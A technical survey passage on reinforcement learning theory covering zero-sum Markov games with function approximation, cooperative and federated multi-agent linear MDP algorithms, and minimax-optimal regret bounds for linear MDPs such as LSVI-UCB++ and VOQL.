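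The counterexample is rock-paper-scissors with seven candidate payoff matrices. One is the true matrix, three each raise a different one of player 1's winning payoffs from 1 to 1.1, and three each lower a different one of its losing payoffs from −1 to −1.1. An optimistic player 1 can choose both its strategy and the most favourable matrix. Each matrix improves only one row, so player 1 does best by putting all its probability on a single action, and the same is true of player 2. But for any pair of fixed actions in rock-paper-scissors, at least one player would gain by switching, so no two optimistic policies are best responses to each other.

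Jin, Liu and Yu therefore give the two players different roles, an idea they take from the StarCraft program AlphaStar. The main player adopts the Nash policy of the most optimistic Q function consistent with the data. The other player, the exploiter, looks for the best response to that policy. If the main player's optimistic value is close to the exploiter's estimate of the policy's value against a best response, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise the two play an episode, which produces data about the main player's weaknesses. The method finds a near-optimal policy for one player, and running it again with the roles swapped finds one for the other.

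For linear games, this takes about d²H²/ε² episodes when the total reward per episode is at most 1. When the reward can be up to 1 per step, it takes about d²H⁴/ε², which is fewer than OMNI-VI requires by a factor of d. The saving comes from using a class of linear functions without bonuses, so the logarithm of its covering number is of order d rather than d². The theory also requires only that Bellman updates stay within the class, which is a weaker assumption than linear transitions. But the algorithm has to search over all functions consistent with the data and is not computationally efficient.

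In *Towards General Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2021) study a learner that controls both players and one that faces an arbitrary opponent. In the second setting, they improve the previous regret bound for linear games by a factor of √d. *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games* (2022) credits the two papers with the first algorithms for general function classes in zero-sum games, but says that technical difficulties prevent their extension to nonlinear games with more than two players.

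### Learning from a fixed dataset

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot explore, so it uses pessimism. Each player relies on the estimate that is worse for itself. In the tabular algorithm of *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022), player 1 solves the zero-sum game with payoffs Q⁻ and player 2 solves the one with payoffs Q⁺, so neither needs a general-sum equilibrium. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) gives a minimax-optimal sample complexity for the tabular case. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022) applies pessimism to linear games, and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) achieves a nearly optimal rate. The dataset has to cover each player's equilibrium policy against the other policies its opponent might use, because data from equilibrium play alone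 don't show what happens when one player deviates. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) extends the theory beyond linear features.

### Is the rounding necessary?

Xie and colleagues left open whether a better analysis of OMNI-VI could avoid rounding. The later algorithms do not settle this, because they change the model or the method. Nash-UCRL avoids rounding only because its model lets it keep old targets. Jin, Liu and Yu do not compute CCEs, but when the function class is infinite, as with linear functions, they replace it with a finite cover before the algorithm starts. The exploiter's regression targets depend on the main player's policy, which can jump when the estimates change slightly, so the cover serves much the same purpose as FIND_CCE's rounding.

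Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, studied games whose transitions may differ from those in the training data. Their method solves zero-sum games in each state, sometimes plays exploiting responses, and tests its estimates on fresh data. But they measure regret as V* − V^{π,ν} for the pair of policies played, and they point out that a small value does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium, because the players' errors can cancel if both play badly.

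A learner that only has to return good policies at the end can avoid the rounding by using both an optimistic estimate Q⁺ and a pessimistic estimate Q⁻. In each state, let V⁺ and V⁻ be the values of the zero-sum games with payoffs Q⁺ and Q⁻, respectively. Small changes in the payoffs change these values only slightly, so the single-agent cover applies to each.

While exploring, player 1 uses its equilibrium strategy for Q⁺ and player 2 uses its own for Q⁻. Player 1 therefore earns at least V⁺ under Q⁺ against any opponent, and player 2 holds any opponent to at most V⁻ under Q⁻. Hence V⁺ − V⁻ is at most the average of Q⁺ − Q⁻ over the action pairs they play, and this average shrinks as data accumulate.

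The learner then returns the opposite strategies, player 1's for Q⁻ and player 2's for Q⁺. Backward induction shows that the first guarantees player 1 at least V⁻ and the second holds player 1 to at most V⁺, so their duality gap is at most V⁺ − V⁻. The learner again needs about d³H⁴/ε² episodes, but it doesn't use a CCE or a net.

In the earlier example with two uncertain entries, the players explore with (a₁, b₂), the pair for which separate choices failed, and the learner returns (a₂, b₁). The returned pair has a duality gap of 0.2, within the certified bound of 0.5. The exploration pair has a gap of 0.8, and this argument does not show that such gaps shrink. Theorem 1 is stronger in this respect because it bounds the duality gap of the policies OMNI-VI uses while learning.

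## Cooperating agents that pool their data (2021 to 2026)

Agents can make learning easier for each other by sharing data, whereas opposed players make it harder because each has to guard against the other. Suppose m robots practise the same task in separate rooms. No robot affects another's states or rewards, so they have no strategic conflict, and each can learn from what the others have tried. In the theory, each agent acts in its own copy of the same linear MDP and exchanges messages with a central server between episodes. The open questions are how much sharing speeds up learning and how many messages it needs.

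Let K be the total number of episodes across all m agents, so that each agent plays n = K/m if they play equally often. The group's regret is the sum over all K episodes. A single LSVI-UCB agent that played all of them would have regret of order √(d³H⁴K). If the m agents learn alone, each has regret of order √(d³H⁴n), and together they have m times as much, which is √(d³H⁴mK). Learning alone therefore multiplies the regret bound by √m for the same total data. For example, take ten features, ten steps and 100 agents playing 100,000 episodes each. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, pooling reduces the bound on average loss per episode from 10, the maximum reward in an episode, to 1.

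### Isolated and pooled learners on the same data

In LSVI-UCB's proof, the regret is mostly 2β times the sum of the widths √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Take the simplest case, with one feature that always equals 1 and λ = 1. The width after N observations is then 1/√(N + 1). Let 16 agents play 100 episodes each, using their own new data between exchanges, and add up the widths at one step h:

| How the agents share | Exchanges | Sum of widths |
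|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 297 |
| After 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 episodes | 7 | 100 |
| After every episode but the last | 99 | 90 |
| One agent plays all 1,600 episodes | None needed | 79 |

An isolated agent's widths add up to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√100, or about 18.6, and there are 16 such agents. Even constant sharing doesn't quite match the single agent, because all 16 play each episode before seeing the others' results.

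Seven exchanges bring most of the gain, because a new batch of data matters less as the total grows. This schedule results when an agent calls for an exchange each time its own new observations reach a sixteenth of the shared total. With many features, counting observations is not enough, because the new data may lie in directions that the group has hardly explored.

### CoopLSVI and its trigger

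Dubey and Pentland (2021), in *Provably Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, replaced the count with a determinant. In their algorithm, CoopLSVI, all agents play at the same time, and each runs LSVI-UCB on the shared data plus whatever it has collected since the last exchange. Let Λ be the Gram matrix of the shared data at some step, Λ_new the sum of φφᵀ over the agent's own new data, and Δ the number of episodes since the last exchange. An agent calls for an exchange when, at any step,

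Δ · log[det(Λ + Λ_new) / det Λ] ≥ γ.

All agents then send their new transitions to the server, which sends everyone the full set. The threshold γ sets the balance between regret and communication. The regret is of order

√(d³H⁴K) + d²H²m√γ,

up to logarithms. The second term is the price of delay, and it is no larger than the first if γ is at most n/(dm).

For any q, at most n/q of the gaps between exchanges can last q episodes or more. During each shorter gap, the log determinant at some step grows by at least γ/q. Its total growth at any one step is at most about d log K, so each step can account for at most about (q/γ)·d log K short gaps. Choosing q to minimize the sum of the two counts, and allowing for all H steps, gives at most about 2H√(dn log K/γ) exchanges.

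With γ = n/(dm), this is 2dH√(m log K), which grows extremely slowly with the amount of play. Dubey and Pentland use a threshold about m times smaller and state that it leads to dHm³ exchanges, but their lemma gives only about 2dHm. Each exchange involves all m agents, so the total is about dHm² messages.

### Where the number of agents enters the proof

m appears in the union bound, the cover and the sum of the widths, but only the last of these affects the regret by more than a logarithm.

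The proof also needs a union bound over exchange times, because which data an agent holds depends on when the last exchange took place, and that depends on the data. Once the episode of the last exchange is fixed in advance, the agent's data are a predetermined part of all agents' experience, and the inequality for a fixed function applies. The union bound over all possible exchange episodes, agents, current episodes and steps covers at most mHn² cases. For the 100 agents above, that is 10^13 cases, whose logarithm is about 30, compared with the thousands that the bonus matrix contributes.

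The cover barely changes. Every agent's value function has the same form as in LSVI-UCB, and the bound on its weights is the one for a single agent with K episodes. One cover therefore serves all the agents. (Theorem 1 of the paper gives β as H√d, but the proof uses dH, as the cover requires.)

The sum of the widths is harder to bound because each agent uses a stale Gram matrix, which lacks the other agents' latest data. If A is the stale matrix and B the complete one, a width computed from A is at most √(det B/det A) times the width computed from B. As long as the determinant of the complete matrix no more than doubles between exchanges, stale widths are too large by at most a factor of √2, and the elliptical potential argument gives the usual √(dK) bound on their sum.

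The determinant can more than double in only about d log K of the gaps. Within such a gap, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of one agent's widths by the square root of the product of Δ and the growth of its log determinant, and the trigger keeps this bound near √γ. Over m agents and d gaps, the widths sum to dm√γ. Multiplying by β and by the H steps gives the delay term d²H²m√γ.

### Agents whose environments differ

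Agents' environments differ in practice, so Dubey and Pentland first let rewards and transition probabilities differ between agents by up to ξ. They treat the other agents' data as slightly wrong, much as Jin and colleagues treat a model that is only approximately linear, and enlarge β to account for the error. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Exploration in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved for a related algorithm that the extra regret is of order ξdH²K.

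An agent that learns alone avoids this loss of ξdH² per episode. Its average loss after n episodes is √(d³H⁴/n), which falls to the same level at n = d/ξ². With ten features (d = 10) and differences of one percentage point (ξ = 0.01), an agent that plays more than about 100,000 episodes would do better to stop using the other agents' data. This compares upper bounds, so it is only a rule of thumb.

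For larger differences, each agent i needs a known vector κ_i of k numbers describing its environment. The transitions are then

P_h(· | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ_h(·) + κ_i·ν_h(·),

where ν_h is unknown, and the rewards have the same form. The agents run CoopLSVI with the combined features (φ, κ_i), so the dimension rises from d to d + k. The bonus matrix has (d + k)² entries to cover, which raises β to order (d + k)H. The regret becomes

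(d + k)H²√((d + χ)K),

where χ is the number of independent directions among the agents' description vectors.

If all agents have the same description, χ = 1, but the size of the cover still depends on all k features. With d = 10 and k = 5, the bound is 1.57 times the one without descriptions. Dubey and Pentland call this an artifact of their analysis. Since the descriptions are known, rewriting them in χ coordinates before learning starts should remove the excess. When χ = k, the bound for pooled data is smaller than the bound for isolated agents only if the number of agents m exceeds (1 + k/d)³. If k = d, this requires more than eight agents.

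The model is also restrictive. The term κ_i·ν_h does not depend on the state or action, so two environments can differ only by a shift that is the same for every next-state distribution. Suppose going right in the three-room corridor succeeds with probability 1/2 for one agent and 2/3 for another, while going left always works for both. The model can't represent this small difference with the tabular features.

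### A team in one environment

Dubey and Pentland also use the name CoopLSVI for a different problem, in which all m agents act simultaneously in one environment and their joint action determines the next state. Each agent has its own reward, and the aim is to find Pareto-optimal joint policies, under which no agent can gain without another losing.

In each episode, the algorithm draws random weights for the agents' rewards, and all agents follow the joint policy that looks best for the weighted sum. With the weights fixed, this is a single-agent problem with joint features. The regret over K joint episodes is of order d^{3/2}H²√K if the agents communicate often enough. Having m agents does not improve the regret by a factor of √m, because the team produces one trajectory per episode rather than m. The algorithm must also maximize over all joint actions, of which there are A^m if each agent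 has A actions. The agents must follow the team's plan even when it lowers their own reward. If they pursued their own rewards, the learner would have to look for an equilibrium.

### Agents that report at different times

Back in separate copies of the environment, CoopLSVI needs every agent to play in every round and to respond whenever one of them calls for an exchange. A lost connection would hold up the group. Min, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement. In their model, one agent plays in each episode, in any order. It keeps its policy fixed until its new data satisfy

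det(Λ + Λ_new) / det Λ > 1 + α

at some step. It then uploads those data, downloads everything on the server and computes a new policy. The other agents do nothing.

Their proof sets β to order dH·C, up to logarithms, where C = m√α + √(1 + mα). The regret is of order

C√(1 + mα) · d^{3/2}H²√K,

and the agents contact the server about dH(m + 1/α) times, again up to logarithms. With α = 1/m², C is below 2.5, which leaves regret of order d^{3/2}H²√K and about dHm² messages. Ten agents would use α = 0.01, so each would report as soon as its new data raised a determinant by 1%.

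Uneven reporting breaks the concentration argument in a new way. The inequality for a fixed function requires observations in a fixed order, with each feature vector chosen before its error appears. The server instead receives an irregular selection of data from all the agents' episodes, and that selection depends on what the agents observed. For example, an agent might report soon after surprising transitions but delay reporting ordinary ones, so the errors in the uploaded data need not average out.

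Min and colleagues write the uploaded errors as all errors minus those not yet uploaded. The inequality applies to both terms because the sum over all K episodes has a natural order, and the data that one agent has not uploaded come from a run of its own consecutive episodes.

If an agent has not triggered, its Λ_new is at most α times the server's Gram matrix in every direction. Summed over all m agents, this makes the complete Gram matrix at most 1 + mα times the server's. Measuring the total error with the server's matrix instead of the complete one therefore introduces a factor of √(1 + mα). Each agent's unsent errors add a term proportional to √α, so m agents add m√α. The factor and the added terms together make up C. The single-agent cover then extends the result to the value functions that the algorithm computes.

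Bounding the sum of the widths takes another argument, because an agent's matrix falls behind the server's while others upload. Nothing an agent does between two contacts with the server affects the other agents, so the proof can reorder the episodes so that each agent plays all its episodes between two contacts in a row. Its widths are then too large by at most a factor of √(1 + mα). The proof handles the episodes that end in a contact separately, which adds a term of order dH²m, up to logarithms, that doesn't grow like √K.

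Only the term m√α requires α to be as small as 1/m². This term comes from adding the agents' unsent errors as if they all pointed the same way. The technique from CoopLSVI's proof seems to avoid this. The server's data depend only on when each agent last uploaded, and there are about K^m combinations of upload times. For each combination, the inequality applies directly to the server's data. A union bound over all combinations adds m log K to a logarithm that is already of order d². If m is at most about d², β would stay at order dH with α = 1/m, and about dHm messages would be enough.

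### How many messages are necessary

Min and colleagues also proved that if K is at least dm and an algorithm sends fewer than dm/11,400 messages on average, then its expected regret on some linear MDP is at least of order H√(dmK). Such an algorithm therefore cannot avoid the factor of √m that agents incur when they learn in isolation.

The hard problem has about d/2 starting states. In each, the agent chooses between two actions, one of which is slightly more likely to lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. The agents face the starting states one at a time, in d/2 blocks, and each agent plays 2K/(dm) episodes per block. Learning about one starting state doesn't help with the next, so an agent that doesn't contact the server during a block must learn the better action alone, with regret of order H√(K/(dm)). Over m agents and d/2 blocks, this adds up to order H√(dmK).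 To avoid this, a fixed fraction of the agents must contact the server in a fixed fraction of the blocks, which takes a number of messages proportional to dm.

The constant makes the theorem weak in practice. With ten features and 100 agents, it applies only to algorithms that send fewer than 0.09 messages on average. The pooled guarantee d^{3/2}H²√K also falls below H√(dmK) only when m exceeds d²H², which is 10,000 agents for ten features and ten steps. The lower bound shows how communication must grow with d and m, but the algorithm's dHm² messages exceed it by a factor of Hm.

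### Exploring with random noise

A bonus based on the Gram matrix is hard to compute outside linear models, so Hsu and colleagues replaced it with random noise in two methods. CoopTS-PHE adds Gaussian noise to every stored reward and to the ridge penalty, refits the regression on the order of d times, and uses the largest fitted value. CoopTS-LMC instead adds noise to the gradient descent steps. In the linear theory, both methods use CoopLSVI's trigger and match its regret of order d^{3/2}H²√K with about dHm² messages. The analysis uses an additional cover to prove optimism at every state and action. According to the paper, several earlier analyses proved it only at the state-action pairs the algorithm visits.

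The regret bounds for synchronous and asynchronous agents are the same when the total amount of data is equal. Hsu and colleagues argue from a table of average regrets that agents learn better when they synchronise than when they report at different times. The difference in their table arises because K counts episodes per agent in their bound but episodes across all agents in the asynchronous one.

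CoopTS-PHE and CoopTS-LMC were also tested with deep Q-networks, which estimate Q with a neural network. One task was a chain of 25 states with a reward of 0.001 at the near end and 1 at the far end. With three agents, both methods did better on average over ten runs than four other versions of deep Q-learning. They also did better with four agents playing *Super Mario Bros* in different environments, where CoopTS-LMC did clearly better than CoopTS-PHE. In a building-heating task, the agents trained on weather from several cities, and both methods had higher mean returns when tested on Tampa's weather. These results suggest that the exploration methods work beyond linear features, but the experiments don't test the bounds for the linear case.

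### Sending sums instead of trajectories

The algorithms described so far send raw transitions, so the amount of data they send grows in proportion to K even when the number of messages does not. Hospitals may also be unable to share patients' records. Federated learning keeps raw data with each agent and sends only summaries. *Federated Q-Learning* (2023) did this with communication that grows logarithmically, but only for tabular problems, where visit counts can serve as summaries.

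With linear features, the obvious summaries of an agent's data are the Gram matrix and the vector Σφ·(target). The server can add the Gram matrices, but it must also recompute the targets at each update, which it cannot do without the transitions.

In *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Liang, Zhang and Xue (2026) solved this by synchronising one step at a time. Their algorithm, Fed-LSVI, works backwards from step H. Once the server has broadcast the new estimate for step h + 1, each agent recomputes the targets for its entire history at step h and sends their weighted sum, a vector of d numbers. The server adds up these vectors, solves the regression and broadcasts the result. This result is exactly what the server would have computed from the raw data, but each exchange requires H round trips.

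The regret is again of order √(d³H⁴K) when n is at least dm. The trigger is slightly different: an agent calls for an exchange when Δ times the determinant ratio itself, without the logarithm, reaches γ. An exchange after fewer than γ/2 episodes then means that some determinant has at least doubled, which can happen at most dH log₂(1 + K/d) times. Longer gaps number at most 2n/γ. With γ = n/(dm), the total is about

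2dm + dH log₂(1 + K/d).

For 100 agents with 100,000 episodes each and d = H = 10, that is about 4,000 exchanges, and the agents upload about 440 million numbers in total. Their raw data would be 100 million transitions, each of which may take many numbers to describe. If each agent played ten times as many episodes, the raw data would grow tenfold, but the bound on the uploads would grow by only 8%.

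Sharing summaries protects privacy less than a formal guarantee such as differential privacy would. For instance, if agents exchange summaries after a single episode, the matrix φφᵀ reveals that episode's feature vector up to its sign.

With one agent (m = 1), Fed-LSVI becomes a version of LSVI-UCB that rarely changes its policy. Over 100,000 episodes of ten steps each, with ten features, it recomputes its estimates at most about 1,350 times, while LSVI-UCB recomputes them 100,000 times. With ten actions, this would cut the running time from roughly 10^14 operations to about 10^12, with regret of the same order.

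## Removing the extra factor of √d for a single agent (2020 to 2026)

In 2019, nobody knew how much of LSVI-UCB's regret bound, √(d³H³T), was necessary. By the end of 2022, theorists had proved that no algorithm can do better than dH√T in general and had found practical algorithms that achieve this rate when T is large enough. The extra √d, which comes from the covering argument in LSVI-UCB's proof, and the extra √H were therefore both avoidable.

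### A lower bound that fits linear MDPs

Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, proved the lower bound for linear mixture models and then adapted their example to linear MDPs. In the example, the agent moves along a chain of states. At each step it picks an action a, a list of d − 1 entries, each +1 or −1. With probability 1/H + μ_h·a it jumps to a goal state, where it earns 1 at every remaining step. Otherwise it moves one state along the chain and earns nothing. Every entry of the hidden vector μ_h is either Δ or −Δ, so the best action matches the signs of μ_h.

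Zhou and colleagues set Δ = √(1/(32HK)), which is too small for the agent to learn the signs reliably in K episodes. With H = 10 and K = 100,000, getting one sign wrong changes the probability of a jump by about 0.00035, from a base rate of 0.1. Detecting that change takes on the order of 800,000 episodes. Each wrong sign in the first half of an episode lowers expected reward by about ΔH, and the agent must learn about dH/2 such signs. Over K episodes, the loss is of order dH²ΔK, which is d√(H³K), or dH√T.

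The chain also avoids the pairs of opposite feature vectors that kept the linear-bandit lower bound from carrying over. Action a has the feature vector (α, βa, 0), where α and β are positive constants, so reversing every sign in a leaves the first coordinate unchanged.

The example has 2^(d−1) actions, so it does not contradict the better rates for small tables. A tabular problem has d = SA, and its optimal rate, √(H²SAT), is smaller than dH√T by a factor of √(SA).

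### The rates in common units

Papers on this subject scale rewards and define T differently. *VOQL* (Agarwal, Jin and Zhang, 2022) gives a regret bound of d√(HT) + d⁶H⁵, where T counts episodes and the total reward per episode is at most 1. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the bound is H times larger. The table lists the converted bounds for this algorithm, the ELEANOR algorithm of Zanette and colleagues, and the LSVI-UCB++ algorithm of He and colleagues, without constants or logarithms.

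| Result | In episodes K | In steps T = KH | Added term that does not grow with K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | √(d³H⁴K) | √(d³H³T) | None |
| ELEANOR | dH²√K | d√(H³T) | None |
| LSVI-UCB++ | d√(H³K) | dH√T | d⁷H⁸ |
| VOQL | d√(H³K) | dH√T | d⁶H⁶ |
| Lower bound | d√(H³K) | dH√T | None |

### Optimism without bonuses

ELEANOR removed the extra factor of √d in 2020 by not using bonuses, but it required solving an optimisation problem that nobody knew how to solve efficiently. It builds its value functions from linear functions alone, so covering them contributes only a constant factor, up to logarithms.

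Raising a linear function's value in one state can lower it in another, so ELEANOR's estimates may be too low at later steps. But the regret proof only requires optimism at the starting state.

ELEANOR's rate still exceeds the lower bound for linear MDPs by a factor of √H. Zanette and colleagues proved that this rate cannot be improved under their assumptions, which let the reward at a single step be as large and as noisy as the total reward of an episode. According to Zhou and colleagues, the proof covers only the case where the first step has as many features as all the later steps combined.

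### Weighting observations by their variance

The factor of √H comes from the noise in the regression targets. Values lie between 0 and H, so the variance of the next state's value can be of order H² at some steps, but not at every step. By the law of total variance, when rewards are deterministic, the variance of a policy's total reward equals the expected sum of these variances over the steps. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so this sum is at most H²/4, and the average per step is at most H/4.

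In the three-room corridor, an agent that always goes right earns a total reward of 1 with probability 4/9 and 0 otherwise. The variance of this reward is 4/9 × 5/9 = 20/81. The first move contributes 8/81 and the second contributes 12/81.

A regression can exploit this by giving noisy observations less weight. Weighted ridge regression minimises

Σ_τ (y_τ − w·φ_τ)²/σ_τ² + λ‖w‖²,

where σ_τ² is an upper bound on the variance of observation τ. Suppose ten observations of the same quantity have variance 1 and another 90 have variance 100. Their plain average has a standard error of 0.95, but the weighted average has one of 0.30.

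Zhou and colleagues proved a concentration inequality that uses the weights. For errors of size at most R and variance at most σ², it bounds ‖Z‖_{Λ⁻¹} by order σ√d + R, where the older inequality gives R√d. In linear bandits, this reduces the regret from Rd√T to R√(dT) + d√(Σ_t σ_t²). For linear mixture models, their algorithm UCRL-VTR+ has regret dH√T when d ≥ H and T is large.

Weighting does not remove the extra √d in linear MDPs, because LSVI-UCB still computes its regression targets from its own data, so the proof still needs a covering argument.

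### The optimal value needs no cover

Hu and colleagues proposed to deal with the cover by borrowing an idea from the tabular analysis of UCBVI. The proof splits the regression target into two parts:

V_{h+1} = V*_{h+1} + (V_{h+1} − V*_{h+1}).

The optimal value V* is unknown but fixed before any data arrive, so the inequality for a fixed function applies to it directly. The remainder depends on the data, so bounding it requires the cover, but it shrinks as the estimates improve. Once its variance is small enough, even a very large covering number adds little to the error.

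The split is used only in the proof, since the algorithm doesn't know V*. But the algorithm needs a bound on the variance of the remainder, V − V*, to set the weights, so it keeps a pessimistic estimate V̌ alongside the optimistic V. Since V̌ ≤ V* ≤ V ≤ H, the variance of the remainder at the next state is at most 2H times the expected difference V − V̌.

### The error in the first proof

The algorithm fixes each observation's weight at collection but reuses the observation in later episodes with new values of V. A variance bound computed in episode i must therefore hold for the remainder in every later episode j. This would follow if the optimistic estimates never rose, but in LSVI-UCB they can.

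Hu et al. tried to guarantee the bound with a second, "over-optimistic" value function, which was supposed to lie above all later optimistic estimates. He et al. found an invalid step in the proof of this property. Hu et al. inferred that the ordinary estimate V_i is at least V_j on average because the over-optimistic estimate of episode i is at least V_j. But V_i could be 2 when the over-optimistic estimate is 3 and V_j is 2.5. The variance bounds could then be too small for later episodes, so the regret bound does not follow.

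He et al. replaced the over-optimistic function with a simpler method. They take the minimum of each newly fitted estimate and its predecessor, so the estimates never rise. But taking a new minimum in every episode would make the cover grow too fast.

They avoid this by recomputing the value functions only when the determinant of the Gram matrix at some step has at least doubled since the last update. These updates happen on the order of dH times, up to a logarithmic factor. Each one adds on the order of d² parameters, so the logarithm of the covering number is on the order of d³H, regardless of how long the agent plays.

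Agarwal and colleagues independently found another repair. They keep over-optimistic and over-pessimistic estimates but fit them by unweighted regression, and in some rounds the agent acts on the over-optimistic estimate instead of the usual one. In an erratum, Hu and colleagues acknowledged the error, credited both groups with the first optimal algorithms, and repaired their own algorithm with rare updates.

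### LSVI-UCB++ step by step

He and colleagues assume known rewards for simplicity. At the start of each episode, their algorithm checks whether the determinant has doubled at any step. If it has, the algorithm works backwards from h = H:

1. Compute the weighted Gram matrix Λ_h = Σ_τ φ_τφ_τᵀ/σ_τ² + λI, with λ = 1/H².
2. Fit one weighted regression to the optimistic values V_{h+1} of the stored next states, and another to the pessimistic values V̌_{h+1}.
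3. Set Q_h to the smallest of three numbers: the reward plus the optimistic fit and a bonus β√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ), the previous Q_h, and H.
4. Set Q̌_h to the largest of three numbers: the reward plus the pessimistic fit minus a bonus with a larger multiplier β̄, the previous Q̌_h, and 0.

If no determinant has doubled, the algorithm keeps the old value functions. It then plays the episode greedily under Q and sets a weight for each new transition.

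To set the weight, the algorithm needs the variance of V at the next state, which is the expectation of V² minus the square of the expectation of V. The expectation of V² is linear in φ too, so one more regression, with targets V², provides the missing term. The algorithm then uses

σ² = (estimated variance of V) + E + D + H.

E allows for errors in the variance estimate, and D allows for the difference between V and V*. The algorithm raises σ further if the direction φ is poorly explored, so that a single large surprise there cannot dominate the regression. (The printed pseudocode also requires σ ≥ H, but the proof uses σ ≥ √H. With the larger minimum, the argument would lose the factor of √H again.)

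D is deliberately much too large. It is 4d³H² times an upper bound on the expected difference V − V̌, up to a cap of d³H³. The variance of the remainder is therefore at most D/(d³H), and after the algorithm divides by σ², it is at most 1/(d³H). For such small errors, the concentration inequality with a union bound over the cover gives a bound of order

√(d × log N_ε × 1/(d³H)) = √d,

since log N_ε is of order d³H. The large covering number cancels against the small variance. The fixed part, V*, also contributes √d, so a β of order √d is enough.

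This argument needs valid variance bounds before it can establish the smaller β, so He and colleagues first prove cruder error bounds with the full cover, where β̄ is of order √(d³H²). They then work backwards through the steps. The smaller β at step h + 1 ensures that V_{h+1} is optimistic, which makes the weights at step h valid and gives the smaller β there.

The regret is again a multiple of the summed bonuses. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the elliptical potential argument to the weighted features gives

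√d × √(dH · Σσ²),

where the last sum runs over all steps and episodes. By the law of total variance, it is of order H²K plus terms that matter less as K grows. The result is d√(H³K), which matches the lower bound.

Suppose σ is typically about √H. The weighted bonus is then about √(dH) times the unweighted width, while LSVI-UCB multiplies that width by dH. With ten features and ten steps, the multiplier falls from 100 to 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

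Updating rarely also reduces computation. Up to logarithms, the running time is of order d⁴H³AK, which is linear in K, while LSVI-UCB's is quadratic. For K = 100,000 episodes and d = H = A = 10, the total is roughly 10^13 operations, compared with 10^14 for LSVI-UCB.

### How long the better rate takes to appear

With ten features and ten steps, the added term d⁷H⁸ in LSVI-UCB++'s bound equals 10¹⁵, although an agent can lose at most 10 units of reward per episode. The bound falls below LSVI-UCB's only when K exceeds d¹¹H¹², which is 10²³ episodes in this example. VOQL's bound does so only when K exceeds d⁹H⁸, or 10¹⁷ episodes.

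Much of this comes from D. The bound on the expected difference V − V̌ has to shrink to 1/(4d³H) before D falls to about H, the level of the ordinary noise. In this example, 1/(4d³H) is 0.000025, while the values range up to 10. Until the bound is that small, the algorithm gives its observations far less weight than their true noise justifies.

These are upper bounds, so they do not show that LSVI-UCB++ performs worse than LSVI-UCB for 10^23 episodes. But the theorem establishes only how regret grows in the very long run. ELEANOR's bound has no such added term and becomes informative after about d²H² = 10,000 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For realistic numbers of episodes, ELEANOR therefore still has the best of these guarantees, although nobody can run it efficiently.

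The approach behind VOQL extends beyond linear functions. Agarwal and colleagues bound the regret for a general class of candidate Q functions that satisfies a completeness condition. The leading term depends on the size of the class and on how often functions in it that agree on past data can still disagree on new data. The complexity of the bonuses affects only the terms that don't grow with K.

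### When the best action is clearly better

The lower bound uses actions whose values differ by tiny amounts. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, studied the opposite case. The gap of an action is V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s, a), the amount the agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. In the corridor's starting room, going left has a gap of 4/9. If every suboptimal action in every state has a gap of at least Δ_min > 0, then LSVI-UCB, without any change to the algorithm, has regret of order

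(d³H⁵/Δ_min) · log T,

up to other logarithmic factors. An agent that plays a thousand times longer therefore loses only slightly more in total.

The rate follows from applying the ordinary regret bound only to episodes with a suboptimal action. Suppose the agent takes a suboptimal action at step h in N episodes. Its total loss in those episodes is at least NΔ_min, and LSVI-UCB's analysis bounds it above by about √(d³H⁴N). So N is at most about d³H⁴/Δ_min², and the loss is at most about d³H⁴/Δ_min. Summing over the H steps gives the extra factor of H.

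With ten features, ten steps and Δ_min = 0.1, this bound is about 10^9 before logarithms, and it improves on the worst-case bound only after about 10^11 episodes. The same paper proves a lower bound of order dH/Δ_min for small gaps, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of d²H⁴. Assuming a positive Δ_min is also demanding when there are infinitely many states, because the gaps can't get arbitrarily close to zero anywhere. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies gap-dependent regret for linear MDPs in which an adversary picks the starting state of each episode.

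### Results from 2025 and 2026

The worst-case rate for linear MDPs is known up to logarithmic factors, so improving on it requires further assumptions. *Linear Dynamics meets Linear MDPs* (2025) combines the linear MDP assumption with linear system dynamics. Its algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy in about dH²/ε² episodes, whereas the general rate d√(H³K) corresponds to d²H³/ε². The constants depend on the system, but not on d or H. This is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns the hardest linear MDPs.

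The split around V* also appears in work on related models. In a multinomial logistic MDP, the probability of each next state is proportional to the exponential of a linear function of known features. *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (2026) bounds the regret in this model by a main term containing the variance of V*, plus corrections. One correction multiplies the error in the estimated transitions by the difference between the estimated value and V*. Both factors shrink as data accumulate, so their product shrinks faster than either.

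### Which devices would work in games

Some of these techniques also work directly in games. The law of total variance holds for any fixed joint policy, and the Nash-UCRL algorithm of Chen, Zhou and Gu already uses variance weights in two-player linear mixture games. The rule for rare updates depends only on the Gram matrix, so it works for any number of players. In zero-sum games, purely linear value functions give the exploiter method of Jin, Liu and Yu the same dependence on d and H as ELEANOR.

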